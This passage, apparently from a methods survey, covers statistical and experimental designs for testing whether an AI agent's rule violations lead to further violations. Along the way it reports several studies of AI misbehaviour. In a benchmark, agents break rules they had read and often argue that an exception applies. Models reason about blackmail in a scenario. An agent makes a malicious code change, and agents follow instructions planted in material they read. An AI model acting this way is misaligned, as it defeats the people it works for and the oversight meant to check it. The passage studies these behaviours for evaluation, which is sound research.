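The argument requires that runs of a task be independent once its difficulty is fixed, and that long and short tasks have the same distribution of frailties. If runs resemble each other for another reason, such as a server fault that affects a whole batch, the extra agreement looks like a rising hazard. In one of Zhao's calculations, a leftover correlation of 0.1 lowers the estimate of 1/k from its true value of 0.5 to 0.37. Dropping the tasks that every model or no model solved also distorts the estimate.

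Zhao applied the method to two releases of METR's data, counting a model as frontier if it could complete tasks of at least 100 minutes half the time. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the 95% interval for k lay entirely above 1 for all five frontier models in the older release and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. But when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timing people, the interval didn't lie entirely above 1 for any of the ten frontier models in the newer release. No interval in the main analyses lay entirely below 1. The repeated runs therefore give no support for a falling hazard and only fragile support for a rising one.

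### The same steps in a longer task

Interpreting k as a change within a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao proves that if some model satisfying this assumption fits the data on final success or failure, those data cannot show that the assumption is false. Such a model usually still fits when longer tasks have harder early steps, because the harder steps only make success fall faster with length.

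Zhao therefore tested it on tasks whose steps a program could check. The prompt gave a starting number and two lists. At each step the model multiplied its last result by the next entry in one list and added the next entry in the other. The short version of each problem was the first half of the long one, with the same numbers and correct answers. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs of each version.

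In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended at step 24, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Results were better on the short version of the task for 65 problems, better on the long version for 17, and tied for 18.

| Experiment | Model | Short and long versions | Fall in runs correct on the shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
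| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Test of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

Some of gpt-oss-20b's long runs gave no readable answer and counted as failures. Even if all of those had been correct on the shared steps, the fall would have been about 23 points.

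The fall is in the first steps, so errors on later steps cannot explain it. Most of it seems to come from the longer lists in the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists while still asking for 24 results caused a drop of 11.5 points. Asking for 48 results from the same lists caused a further drop of 1.3 points, too few to distinguish from zero. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half of the fall, and asking for more results also made a clear difference.

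In a model of violations, list length would be a starting condition that changes the hazard at every step. An analyst who pools agent runs from short and long tasks could make the same mistake as people who interpreted METR's results, by assuming that step 10 has the same hazard in both. The analyst can avoid this by comparing runs of the same length or including task length in the model.

The doubling argument also works within a single length, without any assumption about how short and long tasks compare. If each problem had a constant hazard, one run would get all 48 steps right as often as two runs of that problem both got the first 24 right. In the pilot, getting all 48 right was 49.5 percentage points less common than two runs both getting the first 24 right, so at least some problems became harder in their second half. Earlier wrong answers cannot have caused this rise, because it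 is in the hazard of a first error. When Zhao gave the model the correct result at step 24 and set the rest as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. The fresh start shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, and we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two helped.

### Checks on a fitted model

The first assumption to check is the distribution of hazards. In the two-type example, the rate of further violations is 23% after one violation at the start and 30% after two or three in a row. A beta-binomial model with the same mean and the same correlation between steps predicts 23%, 36% and 45%, because a Beta distribution always allows for a few runs that are even more prone to violations. If an analyst added an effect of past violations to that model, the effect would probably come out negative, as if agents became more careful after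 several violations. Fitting two or three hidden types, a normal random effect and a gamma frailty to the same logs shows how much the answer depends on this choice. The answer also depends on how differences between runs are assumed to change over time. In Heckman's data, the estimated effect of recent work almost doubled under a simple model of how unmeasured influences fade.

Simulated data can show whether a method would find an effect that is not there. The analyst simulates many sets of runs from the fitted model with γ set to zero, refits the full model to each, and counts how often the estimate is at least as large as the one from the real data. Repeating this with a known positive γ shows whether the evaluation is large enough to detect an effect of that size. Zhao used a similar check on a gap between two estimates of k, one from final outcomes and one from steps within runs. Data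 simulated without any effect of task length reproduced the gap in only 1 of 240 attempts. In an earlier check, the method based on final outcomes was biased upwards, and its intervals missed the true value in two of four simulations.

Another useful test of a fitted model is how well it predicts new runs. Heckman fitted models to three years of data on women's employment and compared their predictions with the next three years. A model that used past employment but ignored unmeasured differences between the women predicted far too few who worked in every year or in none. A model of agents that failed in the same way would predict too few runs with no violations and too few with many.

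Mislabelled outcomes can also change how much a model attributes to each of the two explanations. *Classification Error in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Keane and Sauer, 2009) reanalysed a study of whether 1,812 married women worked in each of seven years. In the original model, the effect of the previous year's work was 1.04, and permanent differences between women accounted for 49% of the unexplained variation. When the model allowed for errors in recorded employment, the effect fell to 0.73 and the share rose to 78%, even though the estimated error rate was only about 1.8%. A woman who works every year but has one year wrongly recorded seems to leave work and return, so these errors make permanent differences look smaller than they are.

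Small error rates can matter even more for violations, because clean steps are far more common. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of clean steps in the two-type example, about a fifth of all its flags are false. If these false flags are independent, they weaken the apparent clustering, and the rate of flags after a flag at step 1 falls from 23% to 20%. Mistakes that repeat within a run make the clustering look stronger. In one version of Keane and Sauer's model, the chance of wrongly recording a woman as employed was 6% if she was recorded as out of work the year before and 25% if she was recorded as employed.

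An evaluator can estimate such error rates by having people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged steps. If f is the share of clean steps that the monitor flags and q the share of violations it misses, the probability of a flag at step t is

h_t(1 − q) + (1 − h_t)f.

The likelihood should use this probability for the flags, while γ multiplies the true violation at the previous step. The analyst no longer observes that violation directly, so the program has to sum over the possible true histories, as in a hidden Markov model. If false flags tend to repeat, f must also depend on whether the monitor flagged the previous step.

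## Randomising the start of a run

An analyst can fit a model to estimate how much runs differ from the outset, but the estimate depends on the assumed distribution of hazards. An evaluator can measure those differences more directly by drawing prompts, task versions and environments at random and running the agent several times from each combination. If a misleading prompt makes runs prone to violations, most runs from that prompt will have many violations, and runs from other prompts will have few.

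### Splitting the variance

Let X be the number of violations in a run and s the run's start. The variance of X has two parts:

Var(X) = Var[E(X | s)] + E[Var(X | s)].

The first part is the variance between starts, and the second is the average variance among runs from the same start. The first part divided by the total is the between-start share. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a run contains any violation, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, write this share as

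V = Var[p(s)] / p̄(1 − p̄),

where p(s) is the probability of the outcome from start s and p̄ is its average over all starts.

Suppose an evaluator draws 20 prompts, runs each ten times and notes which runs contain a violation.

| Runs with a violation, out of 10 | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 |

The 20 observed rates have a variance of 0.0605. Some of that is luck, since rates based on ten runs would differ even if the prompts were equally good. The variance within a prompt whose observed rate is r is about r(1 − r) × 10/9, which averages 0.0778 over the 20 prompts. Luck therefore adds about a tenth of this, or 0.0078, to the variance of the rates:

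- between prompts: 0.0605 − 0.0078 = 0.0527;
- within prompts: 0.0778;
- between-prompt share: 0.0527 / (0.0527 + 0.0778) = 0.40.

Without the correction for luck, the share would be 0.44, and the error is larger with fewer runs per prompt. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* omits the correction. Its estimate of the between-question share for GPT-4o on a set of hard research questions fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, which is roughly the drop one would expect without the correction.

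A related formula in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the reliability of an average over n runs as nV / [1 + (n − 1)V]. With V = 0.40, reliability is 0.40 for one run per prompt and 0.87 for ten, so ten runs are enough to pick out the three worst prompts with some confidence and look for wording they share.

Twenty prompts may still be too few. If one prompt in ten is prone, a random draw of 20 will include no prone prompt 12% of the time. Running 100 prompts twice each takes the same compute and would almost always include at least one. Two runs per prompt is the minimum, because a single run gives no estimate of the variance within a prompt.

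The share also depends on which starts the evaluator includes. Pooling an easy task with a hard one raises it even if prompt wording makes no difference, so prompts should vary within each task. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) show in *Constraint decay* how to separate the effects of different parts of a start. They wrote 80 versions of one programming job, combining eight web frameworks with different requirements for the code, and ran agents three times per version. Comparing versions that differed in a single requirement, they found that requiring a PostgreSQL database lowered the share of checks passed by 19 percentage points, and requiring a particular code architecture lowered it by 9. They measured ordinary failures, but the same design would work for violations.

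Whatever the design, the evaluator should reset the environment before every run and shuffle the order of the starts. Otherwise leftover files or a change of server could affect one start more than the others.

### Freezing the agent's first reading

Some runs may have misread the rule by chance, so a low between-start share is not evidence that violations cause further violations. To check for this, the evaluator can stop each run just before the first step at which a violation is possible, keep the text the agent has written so far, and continue from there many times. This further splits the variance within a prompt into variance between early readings and variance within them.

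The two imaginary populations of 20-step runs show what to expect. In World A, a tenth of runs have a hazard of 0.30 and the rest 0.01. In World B, every run starts with a hazard of 0.015, which rises to 0.20 after that run's first violation. The table gives shares of the variance in the number of violations.

| | Between prompts | Between readings of one prompt | Within one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
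| World A, where the prompt makes runs prone | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| World A, where a chance misreading makes runs prone | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| World B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the evaluator recorded only whether a run contains any violations, instead of counting them, the 84% in the first row would drop to 31%, because 18% of the careful runs have a violation too.

The variance within a reading is exactly the binomial variance, 20p(1 − p), in World A and 3.3 times as large in World B. Such an excess means that something after the frozen text links the violations. It could be the first violation, but it could also be a tool failure or a plan the agent adopted later. To find out, an evaluator would have to branch the run at the violation itself.

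Jia and colleagues used both levels to study whether agents follow an instruction that a third party has planted in material they read. They restored each run at the point of reading and continued it several times. For the model Qwen3-8B, 91% of the variance lay between the restored situations when the agent acted without written reasoning, and 62% when it reasoned first. On banking tasks, where the figure with reasoning was 66%, they also froze part of the reasoning and continued each fragment four times. The first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of the variance still open, the first half settled 55%, and the first 70% settled 62%. The situation and the first 30% of the reasoning together therefore accounted for

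0.66 + 0.34 × 0.36 = 0.78

of the variance. Following a planted instruction may differ from breaking a known rule, and the figures also varied widely between models. For SmolLM3-3B, only 25% of the variance lay between situations. An evaluator has to measure the shares for each agent.

The model itself should have written the frozen text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four models in a fictional scenario where blackmail was an option, continuing the reasoning 100 times from each sentence. It also tested the effect of inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had small and unstable effects on the outcome, while sentences sampled from the model at that point had larger and more consistent ones. An evaluator who typed in a misreading could therefore underestimate the effect of a real one. Sentences forming a plan also mattered more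 than statements about self-preservation, which had almost no effect, so it makes sense to freeze the run after the agent has made its plan.

Longer passages can have a strong effect even out of context. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. When they made the model choose immediately, it gave a probability of 60–67% to the action that matched the reasoning and at most 17% to the one that matched the prompt. This was true even when they used only the first tenth of the reasoning. A model free to keep reasoning might have noticed the mismatch, so these figures probably overstate how strongly early text determines what an agent does.

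Evaluators can also assign plans at random. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that coding agents did worse with a bad, incomplete plan than with no plan. This result also concerns ordinary failures, but it shows that an agent may fail to repair a faulty plan it is given at the start.

### Bad starts and state dependence together

Differences between starting prompts can account for much of the variance in violations even when state dependence is strong. Suppose that one prompt in ten gives a hazard of 0.10 per step until the first violation, and the others give 0.001. Under either kind of prompt, the first violation raises the hazard to 0.50 for the rest of the run. Over 20 steps, differences between prompts account for 62% of the variance in the number of violations. Undoing each violation as it happened would cut the average number of violations per run from 0.75 to 0.22, so most violations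 depend on an earlier one.

The split attributes to the prompt every violation that follows from it, including those that occur only because of the first violation. Fixing the bad prompts would prevent most of the violations in this example, but so would undoing each violation one by one. The excess variance would reveal the second mechanism, in which one violation leads to others, because the variance of the count among runs from a bad prompt is 3.3 times what it would be if steps were independent.

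As in the two-type example, pooling runs from different starts makes early signs of trouble look like better predictors than they are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run its task's failure rate, whatever happens during the run. It will correctly rank a randomly chosen failed run against a randomly chosen successful one 90% of the time across all 20 runs, counting ties as half. Among runs of the same task, it does no better than chance. Across several benchmarks, early-warning systems scored 0.50–0.55 within tasks, where 0.50 is chance, though predictions improved later in the run.

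### Why repeating one prompt is not enough

If every run uses the same faulty prompt, the runs cannot show the prompt's effect. AISI's misconfigured prompt, for example, wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within scope. Running it a thousand times would have given AISI a precise violation rate for that prompt. To tell whether the prompt or the model's general tendencies were responsible, AISI would also have needed to run the corrected prompt.

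Agreement between repeated runs can make a fault look like a sound result. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, four models each answered 200 questions ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its errors on questions where it took nearly the same actions every time and usually gave the same wrong answer. Some of these "errors" were correct answers that the scoring program marked wrong, a fault that repetition cannot reveal. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points for any model.

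### Unequal starts in Unfinished-Bench

*Unfinished-Bench*, from November 2026, shows how much the rate of rule-breaking can depend on how a run starts. Its 97 scenarios are office tasks that an agent cannot finish without breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacks a second signature. The researchers tested 12 openly available models in 13,968 runs. In the persistence condition, they told the agent to keep going until the task was done and sent up to six reminders if it stopped early.

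| | User states the rule | Rule is in an internal document |
|---|---|---|
| Without persistence | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| With persistence | 8.5% | 43.6% |

With persistence, the violation rate for rules in documents ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. By the variance formula, differences between the 12 models account for 55% of the variance in violations, but only 7% when the user states the same rules. The effect of which model is used can therefore depend heavily on where the rules appear. An analyst who pooled the models' runs with rules in documents would be combining runs that differed widely in proneness before any agent had acted.

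Few of these violations happened because the agent hadn't seen the rule. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules with persistence, the agent had opened the relevant section before it first used a work tool. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged a sample of 98 such runs and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting. Some agents may still have misjudged what the rule covered. In 30% of all the violations Claude judged, including violations of rules the user stated, the agent argued that an exception applied.

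The persistence results come from pairs of runs with the same model, task and rule position. In 439 pairs, the agent broke the rule only in the run with persistence. In half of these, it did so before any reminder arrived, when the opening instructions were still the only planned difference between the two runs. In the other half, the agent first received at least one reminder, which is not a starting condition because it depends on the agent having stopped. Chance also played a part, because in 83 pairs the agent broke the rule only in the run without persistence.

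Each combination of model, task and condition ran only once, so we cannot tell from the data how much runs from the same start differ. The scoring also records only whether a run contains a violation, so a run with one counts the same as a run with five. The benchmark provides strong evidence of unequal starts, but none about whether violations cluster within runs.

### Where faults enter

The best point to freeze a run depends on when faults tend to enter. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, so freezing only the first step or two would miss many faults. In 13 runs the fault was present before the work began, usually because a managing agent had given the others a garbled task or a different one.

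Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, which were ordinary failures rather than violations.

Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and nobody has measured how well it agrees with human annotators using the same protocol. In 88 of the runs, people had marked the step they considered decisive, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs. The two labels are defined differently, so some disagreement is expected. Nobody reran the agents to confirm that restoring them would have worked, either. An evaluator could test such a judgment by continuing a run many times from just before the suspected fault and many times from just after it. If the fault matters, the continuations that include it should fail more often.

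## Randomising the violation

Randomised starts show how much runs differ before anything has gone wrong, but not whether the first violation causes later ones. To test that, an evaluator has to vary whether the first violation happens while keeping everything before it the same. Most experiments of this kind have used ordinary errors, so they show how to run such a test and what can distort it, but not how strongly one rule violation leads to another.

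### The design, step by step

Suppose a user has told an agent not to touch an archive folder, and the agent has reached step 10 of a 20-step run. A test of whether a violation at step 10 would lead to more of them has four parts:

1. The evaluator restores the run to the point just before step 10, with the same record, the same files and the same number of steps left.
2. A random draw decides what the history will contain at step 10. In one arm it is a violation, such as deleting an archived file. In the other it is a neutral step of equal length, such as listing a permitted folder.
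3. The agent continues from there, many times in each arm.
4. The evaluator counts violations at steps 11 to 20 only, because the one at step 10 is part of the treatment.

If Y is the share of those later steps that are violations, the estimated effect for this history is

mean of Y in the violation arm − mean of Y in the neutral arm,

and the evaluator averages it over many histories. The neutral step matters because extra text can change an agent's behaviour whatever its content. A deletion test works in the opposite direction. The evaluator takes a run in which the agent broke the rule, removes the violation from the history in one arm, and removes an equally long clean step in the other.

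The evaluator should check that restoring a run works before relying on it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed script from five restored copies of a run and from one live continuation, and required all six to end in the same state. All 200 test states on one benchmark and all 20 on another passed. On the second benchmark, restoring brought back the database and the transcript but not the variables that the agent's code held in memory. Every arm lost these variables, so the loss cannot explain a difference between arms, though an uninterrupted run might have gone differently.

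The task must also offer new chances to break the rule after step 10. If the agent wants only one file from the archive and the inserted violation fetches it, the agent has no reason to break the rule again. In the neutral arm it may still fetch the file at step 11, and the estimated effect would then be negative even if violations make the agent more willing to break rules. Macar and colleagues met a similar problem when they removed sentences from models' reasoning, because the same idea often came back later in other words. They resampled until the idea stayed out of the whole text, and found that statements forming a plan were hard to remove but that removing them had large effects. An agent that retries a violation right after the evaluator replaced it was probably already following a plan.

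### Branching on the agent's own sampling

The agent did not choose an inserted violation, so inserting one may understate the effect of a real violation. In the blackmail scenario of Macar and colleagues, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no effect on the reasoning around them, compared with 11.4% of insertions that the model had sampled at that point. A model may also notice that it did not write part of its history.

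The agent's own randomness offers a way around this. If an evaluator restores the run 100 times and lets the agent take step 10 itself, some of the continuations may break the rule there and others may not. These siblings share the prompt, the early reading of the rule, the files and all the reasoning up to that point, and only chance decides which of them commit the violation. For a given history h, the effect is

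E[Y | V_t = 1, h] − E[Y | V_t = 0, h].

The comparison has to stay within each history. In the following example, a violation at step 10 has no effect on later violations, but violations are more likely in history A than in history B, both at step 10 and later.

| | History A | History B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Violation at step 10 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Later violation, after a violation at step 10 | 40% | 5% | 34% |
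| Later violation, after a clean step 10 | 40% | 5% | 17.5% |

Pooling the siblings produces a gap of about 17 points because most of the violations at step 10 come from history A, as in the two-type example but with histories in place of runs. To remove the gap, we weight each sibling with a violation by 1/p(h) and each clean sibling by 1/(1 − p(h)), where p(h) is the probability of a violation at step 10 from history h. Both histories then count equally in both groups, and the rate of later violations is 22.5% in each group.

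Equal weights give the average effect over the chosen histories. For an operator who plans to undo violations, the within-history differences should instead be weighted in proportion to p(h), so that history A counts five times as much as history B.

Branching works only if some siblings violate the rule and others don't. When Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the Mythos 5 run just before its malicious code change, the agent continued the attack in every sample, so there were no clean siblings for comparison. The evaluator then has to insert a clean step or branch earlier. Branching also fails if the agent always picks its most likely next token, because the siblings are then nearly identical.

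Siblings that reason before acting can differ in their reasoning as well as their action. For example, one may misread the rule and break it in the same step. Comparing the siblings then measures the effect of the whole step, including the reasoning. To isolate the effect of the action, the evaluator can keep the reasoning fixed and change only the tool call, but the call may then no longer match the reasoning.

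### How many continuations a test needs

Suppose the hazard is 0.01 at each step and a violation at step 10 raises it to 0.02 for the remaining ten steps. The chance of at least one later violation is 18.3% after a violation and 9.6% after a clean step. An evaluator needs about 250 continuations per arm for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. An evaluator who looked only at step 11 would need about 2,300 per arm.

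A longer window helps only if the effect lasts. If the hazard rose to 0.02 at step 11 and then fell back to 0.01, an evaluator who scored all ten later steps would need about 17,000 continuations per arm, because the nine unaffected steps would add only noise. It is best to choose the window before seeing the results and to report the first of the later steps separately.

Branching on the agent's own sampling takes more steps when violations are rare. At a hazard of 0.01, the agent has to take step 10 about 25,000 times to produce 250 violations. Most of these draws can stop after one step, since the evaluator needs to continue only the 250 violations and a random 250 of the clean siblings. The total is about 30,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for an insertion test. Branching at a more tempting moment, where the hazard is 0.10, reduces the total to about 7,500 steps. The evaluator can also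 reduce the total by continuing each violation several times, but continuations of the same violation are less informative than continuations of different ones.

The number of histories matters as well as the number of continuations. With J histories and m continuations per arm from each, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

τ²/J + (s₁² + s₀²)/(Jm),

where τ² is how much the true effect varies between histories, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the outcome in the two arms. Suppose that τ is 10 percentage points. In the example where the hazard doubles for ten steps, 250 continuations per arm from ten histories have a standard error of 4.4 points and detect the effect about half the time. The same number spread over 125 histories has a standard error of 3.2 points and detects it 78% of the time. A single history cannot show how far a result generalises, however often the evaluator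 continues from it.

### Errors planted in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether mistakes in a model's history lead to more mistakes. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the models received one new word and had to add its number to a running total without written reasoning. The researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then scored the answer at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Earlier errors could therefore lower the score only by leading the model to make a new mistake at turn 100.

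Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The error-free history was just as long, so it served as the neutral arm. Even with that history, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Length barely affected very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested, which are trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking other models to reason step by step was not enough to prevent the effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to solve the task rather than continue the pattern in its context. They also suggest that the model may have approached each turn more independently because the system removed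 the reasoning from earlier turns. If the second explanation is right, the effect might partly return in an agent that keeps its earlier reasoning in the context.

A later experiment shows that the protection has limits. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the histories of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens for thinking. On 43 problems about shapes in space, the earlier mistakes lowered all three models' accuracy, by 37% on average. On programming problems that each model had already failed once, five earlier wrong solutions lowered accuracy by 36%.

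A difference between the tasks may explain the contrast. Sinha and colleagues asked for something new at every turn, so repeating an old answer didn't help. Nam and colleagues asked the same question again, so the model could copy the earlier wrong answer. In a separate test of seven small models on multiple-choice science questions, at least 75% of the wrong answers given after ten planted mistakes matched the planted answer. Deleting one archived file after another is more like Sinha and colleagues' task, because each violation has a new target, while sending the same forbidden command again is more like Nam and colleagues'.

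In both experiments, more errors did more harm, which matches the form of state dependence in which the hazard rises with the number of past events. Nam and colleagues varied the number of inserted mistakes for three small models on six benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, one mistake lowered accuracy by 10–42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24–62%. When Tian and colleagues inserted correct precedents, by contrast, a single one had most of the effect. Evaluators who study violations should therefore vary how many they insert.

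### Why two figures for the same errors differ

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured the effect of errors both by comparing ordinary runs and by experiment. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and counted an action as an error if the simulation rejected it. The model Qwen3-8B completed the task in 40.1% of error-free runs and 8.2% of runs with at least one error, a gap of 31.9 points.

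They stopped unfinished runs a quarter or halfway through and added one to three rejected actions with their error messages. The agent then continued with the household unchanged and the same number of actions left. In the neutral arm, the added turns contained no errors but had the same number of tokens. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with an unmodified history.

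| Point in the run | Turns added | Error turns | Neutral turns | Extra cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

Three error turns lowered success by more than eight points, but neutral text of the same length accounts for about two-thirds of that drop. The errors lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points beyond the effect of neutral text, and this difference did not rise steadily with the number of errors. Three repetitions at the 25% point gave nearly the same averages, but they reused the same tasks, so their agreement does not show how much the result would change with other tasks.

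The 31.9-point gap comes from comparing different runs. Hard tasks produce more errors and more failures, and a failing run continues until it reaches its limit of 20 turns, which gives it more time to make an error. The experiment removes these influences by comparing continuations of the same run. Dividing 3 by 32 therefore doesn't show that errors cause about a tenth of the gap.

The experiment also leaves out some of the harm that errors do. A rejected action in an ordinary run uses up one of the 20 turns, whereas the inserted errors used up none. Ordinary runs can contain more than three errors, and the agent's own errors may affect it more than inserted ones do. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a few error messages in the history, without the lost time or any change to the world. That effect could be smaller or larger than the average effect of errors in ordinary runs.

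As a rough upper limit, preventing every error would probably raise overall success by nine percentage points. About 27% of the runs had an error, and if they had succeeded as often as the others, overall success would have risen from about 31% to 40%. To measure the actual gain, an evaluator would have to branch each of these runs at its first error, replace that error and any later ones with valid actions in one arm, and compare final success between the arms. This would apply to errors the policy of undoing every violation, which helped in World B and made no difference in World A.

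Wang and colleagues also deleted agents' own errors from their histories. Removing the latest error raised success by 2.0–2.5 points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6–20.0. The two results come from different sets of runs, because two errors could be removed only from runs that had at least two, and agents in those runs may have been stuck. The study did not delete neutral turns for comparison, but adding two neutral turns lowered success by only 3.0–3.8 points, so a shorter history probably explains only a small part of the larger gain. Deletion may have helped so much because the errors were the agent's own, or because it freed agents that kept repeating themselves.

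The same approach could test whether recovering from one error helps an agent recover from the next. In the pairs that Duan and colleagues examined, agents recovered from 56.8% of the errors that followed an earlier recovery, but there was no comparison group. An evaluator could restore runs just after an error, randomise whether the history shows the agent correcting it, and then plant a new error in both arms.

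### How a model comes to repeat a failed call

One error can lead to another when a model copies it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and a calendar. For each test item, Gumaan chose a faulty tool call and measured how likely the model was to write exactly that call, before and after the history recorded it as having failed.

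The failed call became more likely in all six models after the error message, which should have made it less likely. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. When the models always produced their most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

To find out why, Gumaan added a condition in which the history contained the same call followed by a neutral acknowledgement instead of an error message. The total change then splits into two parts:

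log P(call | failure) − log P(call | before) = [log P(call | neutral) − log P(call | before)] + [log P(call | failure) − log P(call | neutral)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the history at all, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed. The first made up 83% of the total, and padding the neutral message to the length of the error message barely changed this. The failed call gained much more than the correct one did, so the rise was not general to all plausible calls.

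Other changes to the history fit the same explanation. Rewording the error message made almost no difference, but quoting the failed call again in the message or recording the same failure two or three times made repetition more likely. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed most of its effect on repetition. Copying was weaker in the larger models of each family, so these results may not apply to frontier agents.

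Gumaan let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carry out 24 tasks on its own. With the usual history, 31% of failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting each failed step from the history raised this to 80%. The model always chose its most likely next token, so deleting a failure restored the context that had produced it, and the model made the same choice again. Random sampling would weaken this result, since the model could then choose differently on the second attempt.

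The two findings are compatible because they concern different calls. In the first test, Gumaan picked a call that the model would not have chosen, and recording it made the model more likely to make that call. In the second, the model had chosen the call itself, and it repeated the call less often when the failure was on record. The effect of an event can therefore have opposite signs depending on whether the experimenter inserts it into runs that were unlikely to contain it or deletes it from runs where it happened. Insertion and deletion tests for violations could disagree for the same reason, even if both are sound. The 80% is also a clear case of spurious persistence, since the model kept failing in the same way with no record of its earlier failure.

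If copying is the main mechanism, an inserted violation should mostly raise the chance that the agent repeats the same command with the same arguments. Evaluators can check this by counting exact repeats separately from violations that take another form or break another rule. A rise in these other violations would need a different explanation, such as a change in how the agent treats rules in general.

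### Separating the record from the world

The experiments so far changed only the record. Many violations also change the world, so editing the record can make it conflict with the world. Pakhomov and colleagues studied this conflict in two experiments, again with ordinary steps and errors.

The first used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values and entering them. At 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value, the researchers left that value in the grid and varied the record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued once from every version. The score, recovery, is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that were correct at the end.

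| Record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With a neutral note added | 51% |
| With a truthful note naming the error and the correct value | 66% |
| Falsified, as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 points over the neutral note (95% interval 12.5 to 18.0), while the falsified record lowered it by 6.4 points compared with the unedited record (4.0 to 8.9). Both edits contained the correct value, so copying a visible answer cannot explain their opposite effects. An agent has little reason to check an entry that its record shows as finished, but this cannot fully explain the loss, because nearly two-thirds of it was in entries that the edit did not mention.

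The two edits differ in more than honesty. The note was in a user message, while the falsified value was in the agent's own action. The note also supplied an answer that a real operator may not have. In a separate test, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited record, while a note that pointed out the error without giving the answer had no clear effect. Much of the benefit therefore came from the answer itself. The falsified record is more relevant to deletion tests, where an evaluator similarly replaces a bad step with a good one and leaves its consequences in place.

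The second experiment varied the record and the world separately. It used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which agents complete tasks by writing code. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped runs of 65 tasks just after the agent changed a database. They then either kept the change or reversed it, and either kept the original success message or replaced it with a message that the action had failed and changed nothing. The shares of tasks completed across 1,040 continuations by the same two models were as follows.

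| Message in the record | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

A success message lowered completion by 17 points when the change was absent and raised it by 10 when the change was present. The difference between these two effects is 27 points, with a 97.5% interval from 14 to 42. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models, and the difference was positive at the same level of confidence in six of the eight models.

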